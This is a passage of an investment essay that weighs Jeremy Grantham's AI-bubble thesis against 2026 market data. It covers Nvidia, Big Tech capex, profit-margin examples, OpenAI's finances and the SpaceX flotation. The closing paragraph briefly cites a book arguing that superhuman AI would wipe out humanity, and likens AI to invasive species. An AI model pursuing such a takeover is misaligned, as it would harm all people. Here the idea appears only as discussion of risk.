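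Nvidia has also increased its commitments to buy from suppliers, from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter, according to the filing summary. Nvidia will owe this money to its suppliers, so it is not an order backlog. The increase suggests that managers expect demand to keep growing, and they know more about their customers' plans than outsiders do. But $390 billion is more than three years of production costs at the latest quarter's rate, so Nvidia could lose heavily if customers cut back. Cisco's managers were also confident before the company wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory it could not sell in 2001.

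### The fall in chip shares

The PHLX Semiconductor Index, the main index of American chip companies, reached a record on 22 June 2026. It then fell 15% in October and 12% in November, its first back-to-back monthly falls of more than 10% since 2008, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026). Nvidia lost 25% of its market value in November, or about $1.3 trillion. By 4 December the index was 36% below its record but still 32% higher than at the start of the year, so only people who had bought fairly recently had lost money.

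Some of Nvidia's fall had nothing to do with demand for AI. Mills (2026), in *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO*, reported that Huang, the company's founder, resigned as chief executive on 12 November after newspaper stories about his private relationships, one of them with an Nvidia executive. The board reinstated him on 23 November, and that decision moved the value of the whole chip industry. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the chip index jumped 14% that day and lost almost 8% the next.

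On 4 December Nvidia missed the deadline for its quarterly report, for the first time since 2006. It blamed a "material weakness" in its internal controls, saying that senior managers had set a poor example and had not reported their relationships as company policy required. Its shares fell 7.8% (Inquisitr, *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%*, 2026). Because of the weakness, investors can no longer rely on the auditor's approval of those controls (Dina, *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, 2026). This raises doubts about the accounts but doesn't show that the sales figures are wrong.

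The missed deadline probably wasn't the main reason for that day's fall, because Nvidia's rivals AMD and Broadcom also fell by about 8%. Investors had also just learned that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months and was almost 20% below its internal target. Ehsan explains that revenue from AI software pays for data centres, which generate the orders for chips. Grantham had this weakness in mind when he talked about shovels.

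Grantham's forecast that Nvidia would lead the others down has held up less well. The chip index had already fallen 27% from its record by the end of October, before Nvidia's worst month. Of two chip funds, the one with more Nvidia lost 14% in October, while the other lost 17%.

Nvidia's share price since July 2025 better supports his broader argument. The company's quarterly profit has doubled in the past year alone, but at the end of November it was worth slightly less than when he called it the seller of shovels.

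## The largest technology companies: from separate monopolies to one contest

Nvidia's biggest customers are competing with one another, and Grantham thinks this competition will determine who gets the money from AI. The Magnificent Seven grew rich in largely separate markets. Amazon was dominant in online shopping, Google in search, Meta in social networks and Microsoft in office software, while Tesla took an early lead in electric cars. Grantham calls them seven monopolies, though he acknowledged on Excess Returns that some were only half monopolies or shared their market with a few others.

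AI has given the largest technology companies the same goal. Grantham says they believe that whoever reaches it first will make more money than anyone has ever made, and he counts about 15 other companies trying to do the same. He expects "blood in the streets" for years. He told Van Sickle in July that companies in a fight like that "do not make lots of money and the stocks get crushed".

Not all seven companies are fully part of this contest, though. Nvidia sells chips to the others and profits from their rivalry, and Chancellor noted in January that Apple was not very active in the AI race. The heaviest spenders are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

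Grantham blames governments for letting the monopolies form. He says the US Justice Department did "nothing at all" as industries became more concentrated after 2000. That is an exaggeration, because the US government sued Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple between 2020 and 2024, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in search. But in September 2025 the same judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search, and two months later another judge ruled for Meta. Grantham once thought governments might move against "the current group of superhero monopolies", according to Morningstar's *3 warnings for investors from the ultimate contrarian*. He now expects AI to weaken their monopolies instead.

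### What the contest costs

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.3 billion a day. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The table shows, in billions of dollars, how their spending plans for the whole year have grown.

| Company | Planned in January | Planned in October |
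|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

In January, Chancellor cited a projection that the biggest data-centre builders would spend 1.6% of US GDP in 2026. By May, *‘Blood in the streets’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put the planned spending of these four companies alone at roughly 2% of GDP. Some of the money is borrowed. Meta had almost $30 billion more cash than debt in 2023, and by January 2026 it had $7 billion more debt than cash.

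Chancellor explains the spending as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two companies each earn $100 billion a year and must decide whether to spend heavily on AI. The table shows one company's annual earnings after paying for its AI, in billions of dollars.

| | Rival holds back | Rival spends |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 100 | 40 |
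| Company spends | 130 | 60 |

The company earns $30 billion more by spending if the rival holds back, and $20 billion more if the rival spends. So it spends regardless of what it expects the rival to do, and the rival reasons the same way. They end up with $60 billion each, although each would have kept $100 billion if neither had spent.

Chancellor quotes Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, saying that the risk of investing too little is "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. This fits the dilemma, but Pichai could say the same if he saw plenty of customers. If AI brought in so much new business that both companies earned $120 billion when both spent, there would be no dilemma, and the spending would be a good investment.

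The companies' latest results also fit that more cheerful reading. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) described demand for AI as "hot". Microsoft did cut its planned spending by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Strong demand doesn't settle the matter, since railway traffic also grew quickly in the 1840s. In its February 2026 paper *Sink or Swim*, GMO studied whether investment booms signal wise investment or too much optimism, but Lichtenberg notes that it did not reach a clear answer.

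### A cost of doing business

Grantham bases his argument about profits on GMO's experience with a room-sized Prime minicomputer. It gave the firm an edge only until its rivals had computers too. After that, GMO had more money tied up in equipment, earned an ordinary return on it and made the same profit margin as before.

For example, a firm with sales of 100 and costs of 90 earns 10. If AI cuts its costs to 72 before its rivals adopt the technology, the firm can keep charging 100 and earn 28. Once the rivals have AI too, the firms undercut one another until the profit margin is back at 10%.

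| | Price | Cost | Firm's profit | Customers save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Only this firm has AI | 100 | 72 | 28 | 0 |
| Rivals have cut their costs to 81 | 90 | 72 | 18 | 10 |
| Rivals have cut their costs to 72 | 80 | 72 | 8 | 20 |

The firm earns less than before AI unless lower prices increase sales by at least 25%. Customers gain 20, more than the 18 that AI cut from the firm's costs.

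The last row depends on whether competition restores the firm's profit margin or its return on capital. Grantham says that both go back to normal, but the two can't always happen together. If the firm needs as much capital as before and competition restores its return on that capital, profit goes back to 10, the price settles at 82 and customers save 18. If AI requires more capital, profit has to be higher than 10 to give investors the same return. Profit margins could therefore stay above their old average even if Grantham is right about returns.

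If a patent, a regulation or a huge base of loyal users keeps all rivals out, the second row of the table becomes permanent. The firm earns 28 every year and customers save nothing. Much of the disagreement over AI shares is about which row a company will be in five years from now.

History suggests that customers usually get most of the benefit. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created for society between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that innovators captured about 7% at first, but that competition then reduced those profits by roughly 20% a year.

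The estimate covers only profits above the normal return on capital, so a company could keep 2% of the value and still earn a fair return on its investment. It is also an average for most of the American economy over half a century. The Magnificent Seven, whose shares are the ones in question, have probably kept much more.

### Buyers and sellers of AI

The minicomputer story is about a company that used a new technology, while the biggest AI companies mostly sell one. A seller's profits depend on how many others sell the same thing. In the example, a sole supplier of AI could charge each firm almost all of the 18 it saves by using AI. The firms' prices would then stay near 100, and the supplier would collect nearly the whole benefit. If several suppliers offered equally good AI, they would undercut one another until they charged little more than it cost to provide.

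The history of Prime, which sold GMO its computer, fits Grantham's argument better than GMO's own experience does. Prime grew quickly in the late 1970s and early 1980s, then lost customers to cheaper workstations and personal computers. By the early 1990s it had stopped making computers.

He is less consistent about how the contest among the sellers will end. "There can only be one", he told Van Sickle, and the companies will fight until only one survives. But the survivor would be a monopoly and could charge high prices, making AI a very high cost of doing business. Most shareholders could still lose money because most would own the losers, though someone who owned all the competing companies might do well.

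Several companies might also survive and leave one another alone. Grantham's example is cloud computing, the business of renting out computers over the internet. He says Amazon, Microsoft and Google all entered the market and "got on very happily". He thinks each worked out that if it behaved discreetly, the others would not start a price war, and all three "made tons of money".

Companies can develop this kind of restraint when they face a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. A company that cuts its prices this year can expect its rivals to cut theirs next year, so all of them may be better off leaving prices alone, even if they never discuss it. The restraint breaks down if they believe that the first to reach some new level of AI will win everything, because rivals would have no later chance to retaliate. If AI turns out more like cloud computing, with a few large suppliers and customers who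 come back every month, the companies will have good reason to show restraint again. The cost of data centres would help them by keeping most newcomers out.

The Seven have already gone years without reverting to the mean, as Grantham admits, which should make investors cautious about his forecast. He says their dominance will be a blip in history, but even if he is right, it could last longer than an investor's career.

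Unusually high profits can be valuable even if they don't last, and Lichtenberg points out that optimists would happily take two or three years of them. Suppose the firm in the example earns 28 for three years and 8 a year after that. To an investor who wants a return of 10% a year, it is worth about 130, compared with 100 before AI. The optimists are right that AI has made the firm more valuable, but an investor who assumes that it will earn 28 forever would pay 280, more than twice what it is worth. Some optimists plan to sell before profits return to normal, but this can't work for everyone, because each of them needs a buyer who hasn't realized that profits will fall.

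### What has changed since January

Some of the evidence in the January essay is already out of date. Chancellor put the AI industry's total revenue at less than $50 billion a year, against investment of a trillion dollars or more. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue alone (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

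OpenAI's losses have grown as well. In the third quarter, it took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, spending about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026). Chancellor cited OpenAI's own forecasts of a $17 billion loss in 2026 and a $35 billion loss in 2027. Four quarters of losses at the third-quarter rate would total almost $44 billion, more than either forecast, though the forecasts may have measured losses differently.

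Comparing OpenAI's revenue with that of Anthropic, its closest rival, requires care because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through partners. OpenAI's annualised revenue in September was $70 billion by that method and $50 billion by its usual one, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026).

The description of AI as an immature technology is out of date. Grantham complained in January that AI models had invented convincing scientific papers when GMO searched for research on toxic chemicals and fertility, and Chancellor cited experts who doubted that existing methods could improve AI much further. In November a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Volunteers who maintain the proof-checking language Lean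 confirmed the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A month earlier OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a major problem about how waves focus, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

Models still make things up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that when OpenAI's best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could not answer a factual question correctly, it guessed 59% of the time.

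Chancellor also argued that investors should care about a technology's use rather than how impressive it is. The evidence on AI's use is more mixed. Companies earn nothing from the extra code AI helps programmers write until they release it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

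His suggestion that AI might become a commodity, like broadband, looks stronger than it did in January. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without paying the developer for each use. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. That is a much shorter lead than GMO had with its minicomputer, which lasted years. But the gap varies with the task, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

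A three-month lead can still be profitable if a company keeps renewing it and customers will pay extra for the best model, but renewing it is expensive, as OpenAI's losses suggest. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are better protected, because even a free model has to run on someone's computers and they can rent theirs out whichever model wins. The danger for them is that they build too much capacity, as the railways did.

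### SpaceX and the hope that it is hype

Grantham's favourite example of a price that only an extraordinary payoff from AI could justify is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also has an AI business. In June 2026 it sold shares to the public at $135 each in the largest flotation in history. The sale raised $75 billion and valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, according to Holloway (2026), in *SpaceX IPO Share Price Slumps Over 50% From Its Peak*. (Deccan Chronicle's *Shares of SpaceX Fall Below Price of Wall Street Debut* (2026) gives more than $85 billion, which probably includes extra shares that the banks had an option to sell.)

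SpaceX was losing money at the time, and Grantham said that about 90% of the revenue projected in its prospectus came from AI. The company would have to earn almost $90 billion a year for its $1.77 trillion valuation to be 20 times earnings. He told Morningstar that its AI was "third-rate" and put the odds of an eventual crash at 90% or more. But he expected the shares to rise first, because Nasdaq had changed its rules to admit SpaceX to its index quickly, which would force index funds to buy.

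The shares did rise, but on 15 July they fell below the flotation price of $135, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026). By early September they had lost more than half of their peak value. They were below the flotation price again in late November and traded at $131.29 on 4 December, according to 金融界's *美股异动* (2026), a Chinese market report. By then, people who bought in the flotation had lost about 3%, and those who bought at the peak had lost much more. Grantham was right that the shares would rise and then fall, but investors still value SpaceX at roughly the $1.7 trillion he found absurd.

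SpaceX's AI income also looks different from what Grantham described. AI brought in more than half of third-quarter revenue, partly through large contracts with customers such as Anthropic, according to The News International's *SpaceX shares fall below IPO price amid AI compute concerns* (2026). Grantham had said that Anthropic was kicking SpaceX's AI "around the block", but SpaceX now earns money by supplying Anthropic with computing power. The share price may also reflect a possible merger with Tesla, which a committee of Tesla's board is considering.

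Grantham thinks the alternative to a crash would be worse. If AI became powerful enough to make $1.7 trillion look cheap, he told Morningstar, human lives would be at severe risk, so "we should wish that it's hype". He compared AI companies to drug makers that sell products without testing them. His argument leaves out a middle case, in which AI earns SpaceX $90 billion a year without endangering anyone. For comparison, Nvidia made $65 billion in one quarter by selling chips.

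Grantham was worried about the danger before the flotation. In his January essay, he called Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) "chilling and very persuasive". The book argues that AI smarter than people would wipe out humanity. Grantham wrote that advanced civilisations have usually crushed weaker ones and that no invasive species has ever made allowances for others. He also saw some hope, because people have come to care more about other groups and species over the last century, and a more intelligent AI might do the same. He doesn't expect share prices to give any warning, since he thinks investors assume that present conditions will continue.
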